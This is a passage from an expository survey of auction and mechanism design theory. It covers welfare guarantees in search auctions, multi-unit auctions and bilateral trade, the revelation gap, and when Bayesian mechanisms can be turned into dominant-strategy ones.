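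Their worst case depends on this freedom. The top slot brings a large number r of clicks, and about r² ordinary slots bring one click each. Alice values a click at about 0.57r, and about r² rivals value it at 1. In each round, one rival drawn at random bids Alice's full value and takes the top slot. That rival pays only the next bid, about 0.43 per click. Alice could win the top slot only by paying its full value to her, so she takes an ordinary one. Each rival overbids so rarely that she meets the condition on average. In 32% of rounds, the remaining rivals also bid zero, and most of the ordinary slots go to advertisers who gain nothing from clicks. Welfare is about 0.68r², while the best possible is about 1.57r². ChatGPT produced the first version of this construction after extensive discussion, and Kroll and colleagues then checked and rewrote it.

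If advertisers never bid above their value in any round, rivals cannot use this strategy. The worst known example is then still the pure equilibrium with 79.4% of the optimal welfare, so the true guarantee for learning bidders lies between 43.3% and 79.4%. Whether welfare can fall to 43.3% depends on the assumption about rare overbids.

Charging advertisers their own bids would improve the worst case. Kroll and colleagues show that this format, the generalized first-price auction, guarantees 63.2% of the optimal welfare at every coarse correlated equilibrium, with no assumption about overbidding, and that this bound is tight. VCG guarantees 100% if advertisers follow their dominant strategies.

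### Evidence from real bids

Measuring the welfare loss in a real auction is hard because nobody observes the advertisers' values. The usual approach infers them by assuming that every bid is a best reply in equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assumed only that advertisers have small regret. Suppose an advertiser has no regret. If a higher bid would have brought her 10 more clicks for $30 more, a click is worth at most $3 to her. If a lower bid would have lost her 10 clicks and saved $20, a click is worth at least $2. Comparing her bids with every alternative gives the range of values that fit a given level of regret. If no value fits zero regret, they raise the allowed regret until one does.

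One study estimated advertisers' values and regret from a week of data from Microsoft's search engine Bing. The data covered nine accounts in one industry that changed their bids up to several times an hour, probably using software. Advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their estimated values. For about 30% of the ads in an account, the estimated regret was practically zero. For the rest, it was spread roughly evenly between 0 and 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, which suggests that the bidders were still learning.

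Nekipelov and colleagues did not estimate the welfare loss, but their figures allow rough bounds on it. If every advertiser earns only 80% of what her best fixed bid would have earned, the 31.6% guarantee falls to 28.1%, so it does not depend much on advertisers learning perfectly. A simpler argument gives a stronger bound of 60% of the best possible welfare, whether or not the bids are in equilibrium, because if all bids lie between 60% and 100% of values, the kth-highest bid is at least 60% of the kth-highest value. Both bounds are rough because the method picks the value that makes each advertiser's bidding look as good as possible, and some advertisers may have bid less than 60% of their values.

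Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Efficiency Guarantees from Data*, estimated welfare without inferring advertisers' values. They defined a version of the price of anarchy that depends on the data, using samples of advertisers' bids to narrow the worst case. This is possible because welfare proofs rely largely on revenue and the bids needed to win each slot, both of which can be observed in the data. On data from a sponsored search auction, their guarantees were significantly better than the worst-case bounds.

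Both studies describe advertisers who maximise value minus payment. More than 70% of advertisers on platforms such as Google now use automated bidding tools, according to industry data cited by Kroll and colleagues. Many of these tools bid to meet a budget or spending target instead of maximising profit, so values inferred from their bids in the same way could be badly wrong.

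## Auctions of many identical units

Investors in government bonds, firms that need emission allowances and retailers of electricity want many units of the same good, whereas an advertiser in a search auction gets at most one slot. In some auction formats, a large buyer can lower the price of everything she buys by asking for less.

### Three payment rules

A seller has k identical units. Each bidder submits a list of bids, one for each additional unit, and no bid on the list may exceed the one before it. The k highest bids win a unit each. The three standard sealed formats differ only in what winners pay:

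- In a uniform price auction, every winner pays the highest losing bid for each unit.
- In a discriminatory auction, every winner pays her own winning bids.
- In a multi-unit Vickrey auction, a bidder who wins r units pays the sum of the r highest losing bids made by others.

With one unit, the discriminatory auction is the first-price auction and the other two are the second-price auction. Many sellers ask each bidder for one price and the number of units she wants at that price, instead of a full list of bids.

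### Demand reduction

Suppose two units are for sale. Alice values her first unit at 10 and a second at 8, and Bob wants only one unit, which he values at 6. The best allocation gives Alice both, for a welfare of 18.

If both bid truthfully in a uniform price auction, Alice wins both units at a price of 6 each and earns 18 − 12 = 6. If she bids 10 for the first unit and 0 for the second, Bob gets a unit, the highest losing bid is 0, and she earns 10. By giving up a unit on which she would have made 2, she saves 6 on the other. Economists call this demand reduction. Neither bidder can now gain by changing bids, so this is an equilibrium, with welfare of 16.

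The Vickrey payment removes the incentive. Alice pays nothing for one unit, because Bob wants only one and the other would go unsold without her. For two units she pays 6, the bid she displaces. Her surplus is therefore 10 with one unit and 12 with two. Taking another unit never changes what she pays for the earlier ones, so she should take every unit worth more to her than the rival bid it displaces. Bidding truthfully wins her those units.

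In the discriminatory auction, suppose Bob bids only for the unit he wants. There is no equilibrium in fixed bids. If Bob bids 6, Alice prefers to take one unit for almost nothing. Bob can then lower his bid, but once he does, Alice prefers to take both units. In equilibrium they randomise. Bob's bid is at most b with probability b/(8 − b), and Alice bids the same amount on both units, at most b with probability 2/(6 − b), for b up to 4. Bob wins a unit 62% of the time.

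| Format | Welfare | Share of the best welfare | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | 16 | 89% | 0 |
| Discriminatory | 16.76 | 93% | 4.76 |
| Vickrey | 18 | 100% | 6 |

The uniform price auction also has an efficient equilibrium, in which Alice bids 10 and 8 and Bob bids 0. Such an equilibrium always exists when extra units are worth less and less to each bidder, but it relies on losers bidding nothing, which is a weakly dominated strategy.

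### How much the uniform price auction can lose

*On the Inefficiency of the Uniform Price Auction* (Markakis and Telelis, 2012) measures the welfare lost to demand reduction when bidders have submodular preferences, meaning that each extra identical unit adds no more value than the one before. It assumes that bidders avoid weakly dominated strategies, so they never bid more for a unit than it adds in value, and they bid truthfully for the first unit.

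A larger version of the example shows how the loss grows. Alice values each of 100 bonds at 1, and 63 small investors want one bond each and bid truthfully. If Alice bids for only 37 bonds, there are enough for everybody, the price is 0 and she earns 37. To win j more, she has to outbid the j investors with the lowest values, and the price rises to the jth-lowest value, w. She would then earn (37 + j)(1 − w), which is exactly 37 if

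w = j/(37 + j).

Suppose the investors' values follow this formula, from 0.03 for the lowest to 0.63 for the highest. Alice then has no reason to bid for more bonds, and welfare is 63.5 when it could be 100. As the number of bonds grows, the fraction Alice buys in the worst case approaches 1/e, and welfare falls toward 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, of the best possible. Markakis and Telelis prove that no pure equilibrium in undominated strategies does worse. They also prove that with k units, Bayes-Nash equilibria in undominated strategies achieve at least 1/(4 − 2/k) of the best possible welfare, which is a third for two units and approaches a quarter as k grows.

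De Keijzer, Markakis and colleagues (2013), in *On the Inefficiency of Standard Multi-Unit Auctions*, assume only that a bidder's bids for her first s units never add up to more than those s units are worth to her. This allows her to bid on units she has no use for. Suppose Alice wants one of ten units and values it at 10, while Bob values every unit at 1. Alice bids 1 on all ten and Bob bids 0. Alice wins everything and pays nothing, and Bob cannot gain by outbidding her because each unit would cost him 1, which is all it is worth to him. Welfare is 10 out of a possible 19. With k units and Alice's value set to k, the ratio is k/(2k − 1), so the price of anarchy, measured as optimal welfare divided by equilibrium welfare, is 2 − 1/k. De Keijzer and colleagues also prove that every Bayes-Nash equilibrium with independent values achieves at least 31.8% of the best welfare (a factor of 3.146),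 and that the same guarantee holds for coarse correlated equilibria.

The worst case combines the two kinds of loss. In a modified version of the bond example, there are 119 bonds, and Alice can use up to 109, which she values at 1 each. Ten rivals can each use only one bond but bid for ten. Rival i bids 10i/(19 + 10i) per bond and values the one bond she can use at ten times that amount, so her total bid never exceeds her value. Alice bids for 19 bonds, every bid wins, and the price is 0, which gives Alice a profit of 19. If she took ten more bonds, the price would rise to the lowest rival's bid of 0.345, and her profit on 29 bonds at 0.655 each would still be 19. Alice therefore stays at 19 bonds, while her rivals hold 90 that they cannot use. Welfare is 88, which is 49% of the best possible 178.

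In larger versions the share falls to 45.7%, so the best possible welfare is about 2.188 times the equilibrium welfare. Birmpas, Markakis and colleagues (2018) showed in *Tight Welfare Guarantees for Pure Nash Equilibria of the Uniform Price Auction* that this is the exact worst case for pure equilibria when bidders submit full lists of bids. In September 2026, Kroll and colleagues proved the same figure for all coarse correlated equilibria when values are known and each bidder names one price and a quantity. They assume only that bidders don't overbid on average. Their worst case for search auctions relies on occasional overbidding, but this one doesn't, because the rivals above never overbid. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked out the proof of the guarantee from the researchers' starting point, and the researchers checked and rewrote it. With full bid lists, the best guarantee for coarse correlated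 equilibria is known only to lie between 31.8% and 45.7%.

The worst case depends on bidders asking for bonds they don't want, which is a weakly dominated strategy. If that behavior seems implausible, the 63.2% figure from Markakis and Telelis is more relevant, at least for pure equilibria.

### A proof for the discriminatory auction

For submodular bidders, every equilibrium of the discriminatory auction achieves at least 63.2% of the maximum welfare. De Keijzer and colleagues prove this by extending the random bid used in the proof for the first-price auction. For simplicity, we assume here that values are known.

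1. Let x be the number of units that Alice gets in the best allocation, and let a be her average value for them. Since extra units are worth less and less, any j of these units are worth at least j·a to her.
2. Alice bids t·a on each of x units, where t lies between 0 and 1 − 1/e and has density 1/(1 − t).
3. Rank the k highest rival bids from the lowest up. To win her jth unit, Alice has to beat the jth-lowest of them, β_j. Each unit she wins earns her at least (1 − t)a. The factor 1 − t cancels the density, so on average unit j earns her at least (1 − 1/e)a − β_j.
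4. Over all x units she expects at least (1 − 1/e) times her value for them, minus β_1 + … + β_x.
5. The best allocation hands out at most k units. Summed over all bidders, the subtracted bids therefore come to at most the k winning bids, which equal the seller's revenue.

The discriminatory auction is therefore (1 − 1/e, 1)-smooth, like the first-price auction of one item. By the composition theorem, the same guarantee holds for any number of discriminatory auctions held at the same time.

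Alice's deviation earns at least as much in a uniform price auction, because she never pays more than her bid. But the seller's revenue may be 0, so it does not bound the winning bids. As in the generalized second-price auction, the proof must assume no-overbidding and bound those bids by the bidders' values instead. This halves the guarantee to 31.6%, and a slightly different range for t raises it to 31.8%. Kroll and colleagues reach 45.7% by having Alice randomise over how many units to ask for instead of over her price. This suits the format because what she pays per unit depends on how much of her rivals' demand she displaces.

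### Bounds for the discriminatory auction

De Keijzer and colleagues prove that if no bidder randomises and values are known, equilibria of the discriminatory auction are efficient for any preferences. Every winning bid must equal the highest losing bid, since the winner would otherwise lower it. That common bid then serves as a market price, as in first-price item auctions.

Randomised equilibria can be inefficient, as the two-unit example showed. *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* gives an example with two submodular bidders and three units in which the equilibrium reaches 90% of the best welfare. With private values the loss can be larger. The first-price auction is the special case with one unit, and its worst case for independent values is 86.5% of the best welfare, so the worst case for many units is at most 86.5%. The exact figure is unknown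 but lies between 63.2% and 86.5%, and de Keijzer and colleagues show that their method can't raise the lower bound above 63.2%.

Bidders with subadditive preferences may be unable to express their values in their bids. For example, the earlier bidder values any one or two of three items at 1 and all three at 2. If the items are identical units, the first adds 1 to her value, the second adds nothing and the third adds 1. She cannot bid these amounts because no bid on the list may exceed the one before it.

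With full bid lists, the guarantee for subadditive bidders is 50%, and an example in *Tight Bounds for the Price of Anarchy of Simultaneous First Price Auctions* shows that it cannot be higher.

The table lists the guarantees. Those for the uniform price auction assume no overbidding, and the Bayes-Nash rows assume independent values. A range means the exact worst case is unknown.

| Preferences and equilibrium | Uniform price | Discriminatory |
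|---|---|---|
| Submodular, pure Nash | 45.7% | 100% |
| Submodular, coarse correlated, one price and quantity | 45.7% | 63.2% |
| Submodular, coarse correlated, full bid lists | 31.8% to 45.7% | 63.2% |
| Submodular, Bayes-Nash | 31.8% to 45.7% | 63.2% to 86.5% |
| Subadditive, Bayes-Nash, full bid lists | at least 25% | 50% |
| Subadditive, Bayes-Nash, one price and quantity | at least 15.9% | at least 31.6% |

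### Losses in real auctions

Estimated efficiency losses in government bond auctions are far smaller than these worst cases. Ali Hortaçsu, Jakub Kastl and Allen Zhang (2018), in *Bid Shading and Bidder Surplus in the US Treasury Auction System*, studied bids in the uniform price auctions of US Treasury bills and notes between July 2009 and October 2013. Treating bids as best replies, they estimated the efficiency loss at around 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent). In 2011, Kastl had used a similar method to study uniform price auctions of Czech treasury bills and found that the auctions captured almost all of the surplus an efficient allocation would have produced.

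This is partly because investors can resell bonds, so they value them similarly. If every bidder values a bond at between 99 and 100, even a random allocation achieves at least 99% of the best welfare. The estimates also assume equilibrium bidding, so they could miss losses from bidders' mistakes.

Electricity is harder to allocate well because producers' costs differ widely. Generators are the bidders in these auctions, and they can offer less power to raise the price of the rest, which is the counterpart of demand reduction. In a 2008 study, Hortaçsu and Steven Puller compared bids with generating costs in the Texas spot market. Large firms' bids were close to profit-maximising, while small firms asked for prices that rose far too steeply with quantity, an error that welfare bounds for equilibria do not cover.

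### Why sellers seldom use the Vickrey format

With identical units, the Vickrey auction is both truthful and easy to run. Yet Markakis and Telelis observe that sellers have largely overlooked it, while the US Treasury has sold notes at a uniform price since 1992.

One reason is that Vickrey prices look unfair. Suppose three units are for sale. Alice values her first unit at 10 and her second at 9, while Bob and Carol want one unit each and value it at 8 and 6. Alice wins two units and Bob wins one, and Carol's 6 is the only losing bid. Alice pays 6 for her two units and Bob pays 6 for his one, so Bob pays twice as much per unit. Under a uniform price, all winners pay the same per unit. Markakis and Telelis add that this reassures agents who bid for an employer, because they never have to explain why a competitor got a better price.

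The seller may also have little to gain by switching formats. Hortaçsu and David McAdams estimated in 2010 that the Turkish treasury would not have raised significantly more revenue by replacing its discriminatory auctions with uniform price or Vickrey auctions, and that the bidders' expected surplus would have grown by at most 0.02%.

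## Trade between one buyer and one seller

In the auctions so far, only the bidders had private information. The seller's items were worth nothing to her, and she kept whatever the bidders paid. Now suppose that Alice owns an item worth c to her, Bob values it at v, and each knows only their own value. They should trade whenever v is above c.

### Why efficient trade needs a subsidy

Under VCG, Bob pays c and Alice receives v, as in the earlier example with values of 10 and 30. Every trade therefore leaves a shortfall of v − c, which is the entire gain from the trade.

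The designer cannot recover this money with participation fees without driving some traders away. Suppose c and v both range from 0 to 1. Bob never trades if his value is 0, so he would stay away rather than pay a fee, and Alice would do the same if her cost were 1. In any mechanism's equilibrium, Bob's expected payoff must rise with his value at a rate equal to his chance of trading, since otherwise he would gain by acting as if his value were slightly higher or lower. Efficiency fixes his chance of trading, so his payoffs in two efficient mechanisms can differ only by a constant, which amounts to a fee. The same is true for Alice, so no efficient mechanism has a smaller average deficit than VCG.

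The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem of 1983 states the general result. Suppose c and v are independent and have continuous distributions with positive density on overlapping ranges. Then no mechanism has a Bayes-Nash equilibrium that meets all of these conditions:

- Trade takes place whenever v is above c, and never when v is below c.
- Knowing their own value, neither Alice nor Bob expects to lose by taking part.
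- On average, Bob's payments cover what Alice receives.

Since the theorem already allows Bayes-Nash equilibrium, giving up dominant strategies cannot make trade fully efficient. It can still reduce the loss.

That loss is usually measured in gains from trade, the average of v − c, counting 0 when there is no trade. The other measure, total welfare, can be high even if nobody trades. First-best gains are those a planner who knows c and v would achieve. Second-best gains are the most any mechanism can achieve in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium when participation is voluntary and the mechanism runs no deficit on average.

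### An example with uniform values

Let c and v be independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. First-best gains are then 1/6.

The second-best depends on how each trade affects the budget. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) restates the general condition, in which allowing trade at a given c and v adds Bob's value to the budget and subtracts Alice's cost. The designer must also leave more money to Bob when his value is higher and to Alice when her cost is lower. With uniform distributions the net effect is 2(v − c) − 1, so trades with a gap v − c above 1/2 add to the budget and trades with a smaller gap reduce it. The trades with the smallest gaps reduce it most and bring the least gain, so the designer gives those up first. The budget balances when she allows trade only if v − c is at least 1/4, and average gains are then 9/64.

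An ordinary way of bargaining, the double auction, can reach this. Alice names an asking price and Bob names a bid at the same time, and if the bid is at least the asking price, they trade at the price halfway between the two. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed this auction in 1983. In one equilibrium, Bob bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and Alice asks 2c/3 + 1/4, so they trade exactly when v − c is at least 1/4. But it is also an equilibrium for Bob always to bid 0 and Alice always to ask 1, because neither can gain by deviating. They then never trade, so the double auction's price of anarchy is 0.

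Two simpler mechanisms do slightly worse than the second-best. The designer can post a price of 1/2 that each of them may accept or refuse, or she can toss a coin to decide whether Bob or Alice makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Bob would offer v/2, and Alice would ask (1 + c)/2.

| Mechanism | Trade happens when | Average gains | Share of first-best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-best | v > c | 1/6 | 100% |
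| Second-best | v − c ≥ 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Posted price of 1/2 | c ≤ 1/2 ≤ v | 1/8 | 75% |
| Random proposer | c ≤ v/2, or v ≥ (1 + c)/2, on a coin flip | 1/8 | 75% |

Measured by total welfare, the posted price would score 94%, because Alice's own value accounts for most of the total.

### Dominant strategies allow only posted prices

Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that posted prices are essentially the only mechanisms in which honesty is a dominant strategy, an honest trader never loses by taking part, and Bob always pays exactly what Alice receives. The argument is short for mechanisms that don't randomise.

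1. If there is no trade, neither person may lose and the payments sum to zero, so no money changes hands.
2. If there is trade, Bob's price cannot depend on his own report, since he would otherwise report whatever made it lowest. Alice's price cannot depend on hers for the same reason.
3. The two prices are equal, so the price depends on neither report. It is a fixed price, and each person can only accept or refuse it.

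A designer who randomises can only draw the posted price at random. Hagerty and Rogerson proved this for several classes of mechanisms, and Jernej Čopič and Clara Ponsatí proved it in general in 2016.

In the uniform example, a posted price of p gives average gains of p(1 − p)/2, which is at most 1/8. The weaker solution concept therefore increases the maximum average gains by 9/64 − 1/8 = 1/64, or about 9% of first-best gains.

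A posted price p achieves at least a share of first-best gains equal to the smaller of Alice's and Bob's probabilities of accepting it, as Preston McAfee showed in 2008. The gain from a trade at p is Bob's gain, v − p, plus Alice's, p − c. First-best gains are at most the average amount by which v exceeds p plus the average amount by which c falls below p. The posted price loses Bob's part only when Alice refuses it, and Alice's part only when Bob refuses it. If the median of c is no higher than the median of v, any price between the medians achieves at least half of first-best gains.

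When Alice usually values the item more than Bob does, the best posted price's share of first-best gains can be close to zero. Suppose that, for any price x between 0 and 20, Bob accepts with probability e^(−x) and Alice with probability e^(x−20). Both then accept with probability e^(−20), whatever x is. The gain v − c is the length of the range of prices both accept, so expected first-best gains are the integral of this probability from 0 to 20, which is 20·e^(−20). At any single price, the average gain per trade is at most 2, with at most 1 for each person, so expected gains are at most 2·e^(−20), or 10% of first-best gains. If prices range from 0 to t instead, the share is at most 2/t. Liad Blumrosen and Shahar Dobzinski used examples of this kind in 2016 to prove that posted prices cannot guarantee any fixed positive share.

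This example is extreme, since trade is worthwhile for only about one pair in 23 million. Riccardo Colini-Baldeschi and co-authors showed in 2017 that the guarantee falls only logarithmically as efficient trade becomes rarer. The problem does not show up in total welfare. Lin (2026) proves in *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* that the best posted price always secures at least 73.8% of first-best welfare.

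### A designer who does not know the distributions

Choosing a good price requires knowing how c and v are distributed. The operator of a marketplace with one rule for everything from postcards to tractors doesn't have this information. Suppose the mechanism asks Alice and Bob only for their values and, whatever the distributions are, honesty must be an equilibrium, participation must be voluntary and there must be no deficit on average. Hartline gives a short proof that no such mechanism can guarantee any positive share of the gains from trade.

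1. "Whatever the distributions are" includes distributions in which c and v each take a single value. For these, an average is the same as an individual case, so honesty, voluntary participation and the absence of a deficit all have to hold case by case.
2. Let ρ be the lowest probability of trade over all pairs with v above c, and take a pair where trade has this probability. (If no pair attains the lowest value, a pair very close to it will do.)
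3. Bob could report a value just above c. He would still trade with probability at least ρ, and he would pay barely more than c per trade, because the mechanism cannot charge people more than their reported value. Honesty must therefore give him at least ρ(v − c).
4. Alice could report a cost just below v, so honesty must give her at least ρ(v − c) too.
5. Together they get at least 2ρ(v − c). But the trade creates gains of only ρ(v − c), and nobody else contributes money. So ρ must be 0.

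If the seller's cost c and the buyer's value v are always a pair for which ρ is 0 or nearly 0, the mechanism achieves almost none of the available gains. This happens because the buyer and the seller could each claim almost the whole gain by pretending to be nearly indifferent to trading, and the designer can't pay both of them that much.

### The random proposer

The random proposer mechanism, which Johannes Brüstle and three co-authors introduced in 2017, avoids this impossibility by letting the traders use what they know. A coin flip chooses Alice or Bob to name a price, which the other accepts or refuses. The designer needs no information about c and v. Any payment goes from Bob to Alice, so the budget always balances.

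Accepting every profitable offer and rejecting every unprofitable one is a dominant strategy for the responder. The proposer needs to know the distribution of the responder's value. The prediction is therefore a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which the responder plays the dominant strategy and the proposer picks the best price given that behaviour. This rules out the kind of no-trade equilibrium that occurs in the double auction.

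Every such equilibrium achieves at least half of the second-best gains. In any mechanism without a deficit, Alice's money comes from Bob, and she can't expect to get more from a buyer with an unknown value than by naming the best single price. So when Alice proposes, she expects at least as much as she would get in the second-best mechanism, and the same is true of Bob. Each proposes half the time, and their payoffs add up to the gains from trade, so the total is at least half of the second-best gains. *A Note on the Gains from Trade of the Random-Offerer Mechanism* (Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer, 2021) credits this argument to Ilya Segal.

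The bound of one half is tight. Suppose everybody knows that Bob's value is 100, and Alice accepts an offer of b with probability 1/(100 − b), for b up to 99. Bob earns 1 on average from any such offer, so he may as well offer 0, which yields expected gains of 1. If Alice proposes, she asks for 100 and always trades, which yields expected gains of 5.6. The average of the two cases is 3.3, or 59% of the 5.6 that a posted price of 100 would achieve. This share approaches 50% as Bob's value grows.

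A comparison with first-best gains is harder, because no mechanism can reach them. *A Geometric Analysis of Gains from Trade* (Hartline and Wang, 2025) proves a guarantee of one quarter of these gains by finding a simple offer for each person, much as smoothness proofs do. Fix Bob's value v, and let X(p) be the probability that Alice's cost is below p. First-best gains for this v are the area under X(p) from 0 to v. Split this area at the price b where X(b) is half of X(v).

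1. When Bob proposes, he could offer b and earn (v − b)·X(b). The area to the right of b has width v − b and height at most 2X(b), so he earns at least half of it.
2. When Alice proposes, she could double her rank in the cost distribution. If 10% of possible costs are below hers, she asks for the price that 20% of costs are below. A price p lies between her cost and her asking price with probability X(p)/2. For every p below b, the asking price is also low enough for Bob to accept. On average she earns at least half of the area to the left of b.
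3. Their best offers earn at least as much. Each of them proposes half the time, so the gains are at least a quarter of the whole area.

Alice doesn't know v, so her offer does not depend on it, and the bound still holds after averaging over Bob's values. The argument fails if c and v are correlated, because X would then change with v. Multiplying Alice's rank by about 3.1 instead of 2 and treating the two people symmetrically raises the guarantee to 31.8%, which Yumou Fei had already reached in 2022.

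*Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2021) proved the first constant guarantee, about 12%. In July 2026, *Tighter Bounds for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Jo, 2026) raised Fei's figure very slightly, to 1/π, or about 31.8%. Two months later, *The Power of Simple Mechanisms* (Bei, Wu and Zhou, 2026) proved a guarantee of 1/e, or 36.8%. Its proof again shifts the ranks of Alice and Bob, but chooses the two shifts at random so that the factors always multiply to e.

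Babaioff and colleagues found distributions for which the random proposer gets less than 49.5% of first-best gains. An AI-guided search by Cai, Gupta, Li and Mehta lowered this bound to 48.2%, and Jo lowered it to 46.0%. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, October 2026) lowered it to 43.7% by nesting copies of one cost distribution inside one another at smaller and smaller scales. The worst case is therefore between 36.8% and 43.7%. For markets with many buyers and sellers and arbitrary limits on which trades can happen together, Bei and colleagues show that the worst case for a generalised version of the mechanism is exactly 1/e (about 36.8%).

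Part of this loss is unavoidable. Liu, Qin and colleagues prove that second-best gains are always at least half of first-best gains and that this bound is tight. Earlier results had shown only that the tight bound lies between 31.8% and 73.6%. In the worst case, there is a positive probability that Alice has the lowest possible cost, and likewise that Bob has the highest possible value. Trade between these two extreme types earns a surplus, which the best mechanism uses to support trades that involve at least one of them. It gives up the gains from all other pairs.

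The worst ratio is higher for common distributions. Bob's value has a monotone hazard rate if, given that it is at least x, the chance that it is just above x never falls as x rises. In that case, the worst ratio is 72.5% for any bounded distribution of costs, according to *From Bilateral Trade to Matching Markets* (Liu, Qin and Wang, 2026). If c and v can each take only two values, the worst ratio is 8/9.

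The random proposer also does well where posted prices fail. In the example with a range from 0 to 20, Bob offers v − 1 whenever v is at least 1. The random proposer gets 73% of first-best gains, while a posted price gets at most 10%. The proposer's offer, unlike a posted price, can depend on the proposer's own value.

### The revelation gap

For a designer who does not know the distributions, then, mechanisms that ask for values guarantee nothing in bilateral trade, while the random proposer guarantees half of the second-best. Feng and Hartline (2018), in *An End-to-end Argument in Mechanism Design*, introduced the revelation gap to measure such differences. As a share of the best possible guarantee, it is

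revelation gap = 1 − (best guarantee when people report values) / (best guarantee of any mechanism).

Each guarantee is the worst ratio, over all distributions, of the mechanism's performance to the second-best for that distribution. The gap is 0 if asking for values causes no loss. For trade between one buyer and one seller, the gap is 1, the largest possible.

In Feng and Hartline's original example, every bidder in an auction has the same known budget. Suppose two bidders have independent values drawn uniformly between 0 and 5.5, and neither can pay more than 1. In a second-price auction, a bidder with a value above 1 bids 1, so the winner is random when both values are above 1. In an all-pay auction, where the loser also pays, a bidder with value v bids v²/11 if v is below 2 and bids 1 if v is above 2, so the winner is random only when both values are above 2. The all-pay auction achieves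 93.6% of the welfare of always serving the bidder with the higher value, compared with 86.3% for the second-price auction.

Eric Maskin showed in 2000 that if the distribution function is concave, as it is here, the all-pay auction achieves at least as much welfare as any mechanism that never pays the bidders. Its rules do not depend on the distribution, so its guarantee is 100%. A dominant-strategy mechanism with the same allocation would charge a winner her rival's value whenever that value is below 2, which exceeds the budget when the value is between 1 and 2. The all-pay auction always charges high bidders exactly 1, which equals their average payment in the dominant-strategy mechanism.

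Feng and Hartline prove that on this example, any mechanism that has bidders report their values and works for every distribution gets at most 99% of the all-pay auction's welfare. They also show that the clinching auction, a dominant-strategy format for bidders with budgets, always gets at least 1/e (about 37%) of that welfare. The revelation gap is therefore between 1% and 63%. Because the proven loss is small, this example is much weaker evidence against having bidders report their values than bilateral trade is.

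The gap can also affect revenue. *Revelation Gap for Pricing from Samples* (Feng, Hartline and Li, 2021) studies a seller who knows only one past value s, drawn from the same distribution as the buyer's value. If she asks the buyer for his value, she can guarantee at most 64.8% of the best revenue for distributions with a monotone hazard rate. She can instead offer the item at 0.824·s and make the buyer decide before he sees s. He knows the distribution, so he accepts if his value is at least 0.824 times the distribution's average. This guarantees 77.2% of the best revenue for the same distributions, because his decision reveals something about the distribution that the sample alone does not.

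All these comparisons face the objection, raised earlier, that the designer could ask the traders for the distributions and cross-check their answers. Choi and Kim showed in 1999 that such a scheme can provide a public good efficiently, and Caillaud and Robert showed in 2005 that one can implement the revenue-maximising auction for an uninformed seller. If designers may use such schemes, they can often reach the second-best in every market, and studying robust mechanisms seems pointless.

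Hartline complains that the model allows too much, but notes that the examples hold up anyway. In bilateral trade, value-reporting mechanisms guarantee nothing, so the gap between them and the best alternative is total, however well that alternative performs. With common budgets, the all-pay auction reaches the second-best, so reports of the distribution could not improve on it. In the pricing example, the seller has only one buyer and so no second report to compare with his. This defence is fair, although the random proposer's guarantee still depends on traders knowing their market. It does not cover the bad offers that a proposer with wrong beliefs makes.

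### Turning Bayesian mechanisms into dominant-strategy ones

A result from auction theory seems to contradict much of this section. *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model* (Manelli and Vincent, 2010) proved that for any Bayes-Nash equilibrium of a single-item auction, some dominant-strategy mechanism gives every bidder the same expected chance of winning and expected payment. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2013) extended this well beyond auctions, including to bilateral trade. The equivalent mechanism preserves the average social surplus and each person's expected payoff given their own value.

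Suppose two bidders each have a low or a high value with equal probability, and a mechanism gives each of them the item with probability 1/2 if their values match and 1/4 if they differ. On average, a bidder wins with probability 3/8 whether her value is low or high, so suitable payments make honesty a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. Honesty cannot be dominant, because against a low rival a higher value lowers her chance from 1/2 to 1/4. The conversion replaces this rule with one that gives each bidder the item with probability 3/8 in every case. The averages are the same, and her chance never falls as her value rises. To prove that such a replacement always exists, Gershkov and colleagues choose, among all rules with the right averages, the one with the smallest sum of squared probabilities.

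The theorem requires each person's private information to be a single number that is independent of the others' and affects only their own payoff, linearly. Gershkov and colleagues give counterexamples when these conditions fail. In one, two bidders each receive a signal of 1 or 10, and each values the item at her own signal plus twice her rival's. The best Bayesian mechanism achieves average welfare of 16.9, compared with 16.5 for the best mechanism in which truthful reporting is an ex-post equilibrium.

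*Wherefore BIC = DIC?* (Whitmeyer, 2026) shows that the equivalence holds in every environment with finitely many types and outcomes and independent information if every difference in how people compare outcomes comes from one number. Otherwise, it fails in some environment, and this can happen with as few as three types and three outcomes. Bidders who value many bundles in different ways typically differ by more than one number, so the equivalence offers little help with combinatorial auctions.

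Alice and Bob meet the conditions. In the uniform example, the designer can keep the second-best rule of trading when v − c is at least 1/4 and make honest reporting a dominant strategy by charging Bob c + 1/4 and paying Alice v − 1/4. Bob then pays the lowest value he could have reported and still traded, and Alice receives the highest cost she could have reported and still traded. Neither of them ever loses by taking part, and the average gains from trade are still 9/64.

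The budget no longer balances in each trade. If c is 0.3 and v is 0.7, Bob pays 0.55, Alice receives 0.45, and 0.10 is left over. If c is 0.1 and v is 0.9, Bob pays 0.35, Alice receives 0.65, and somebody has to add 0.30. The surpluses and deficits cancel out on average, but four trades in nine run a deficit. The theorem preserves average payments but not the balance in each trade, which is the condition that restricted dominant-strategy mechanisms to posted prices.

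Whether this matters depends on who runs the market. A platform that handles many similar trades and knows the distributions can absorb the deficits and loses nothing by making honesty a dominant strategy. Bei and colleagues' version of the random proposer also balances the budget only on average. The designer works out the offers herself, and honesty is a dominant strategy. Two people trading on their own have nobody to cover a shortfall. A platform that is wrong about the distributions could also lose money on every trade. If c were always 0 and v always 1, the payments above would cost it 0.50 each time.

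## Scheduling tasks and assigning items without money

Relying on equilibrium helped an uninformed designer in trade between one buyer and one seller, but in the two problems below, giving up truthfulness gains little or nothing in the worst case.

### Scheduling tasks on private machines

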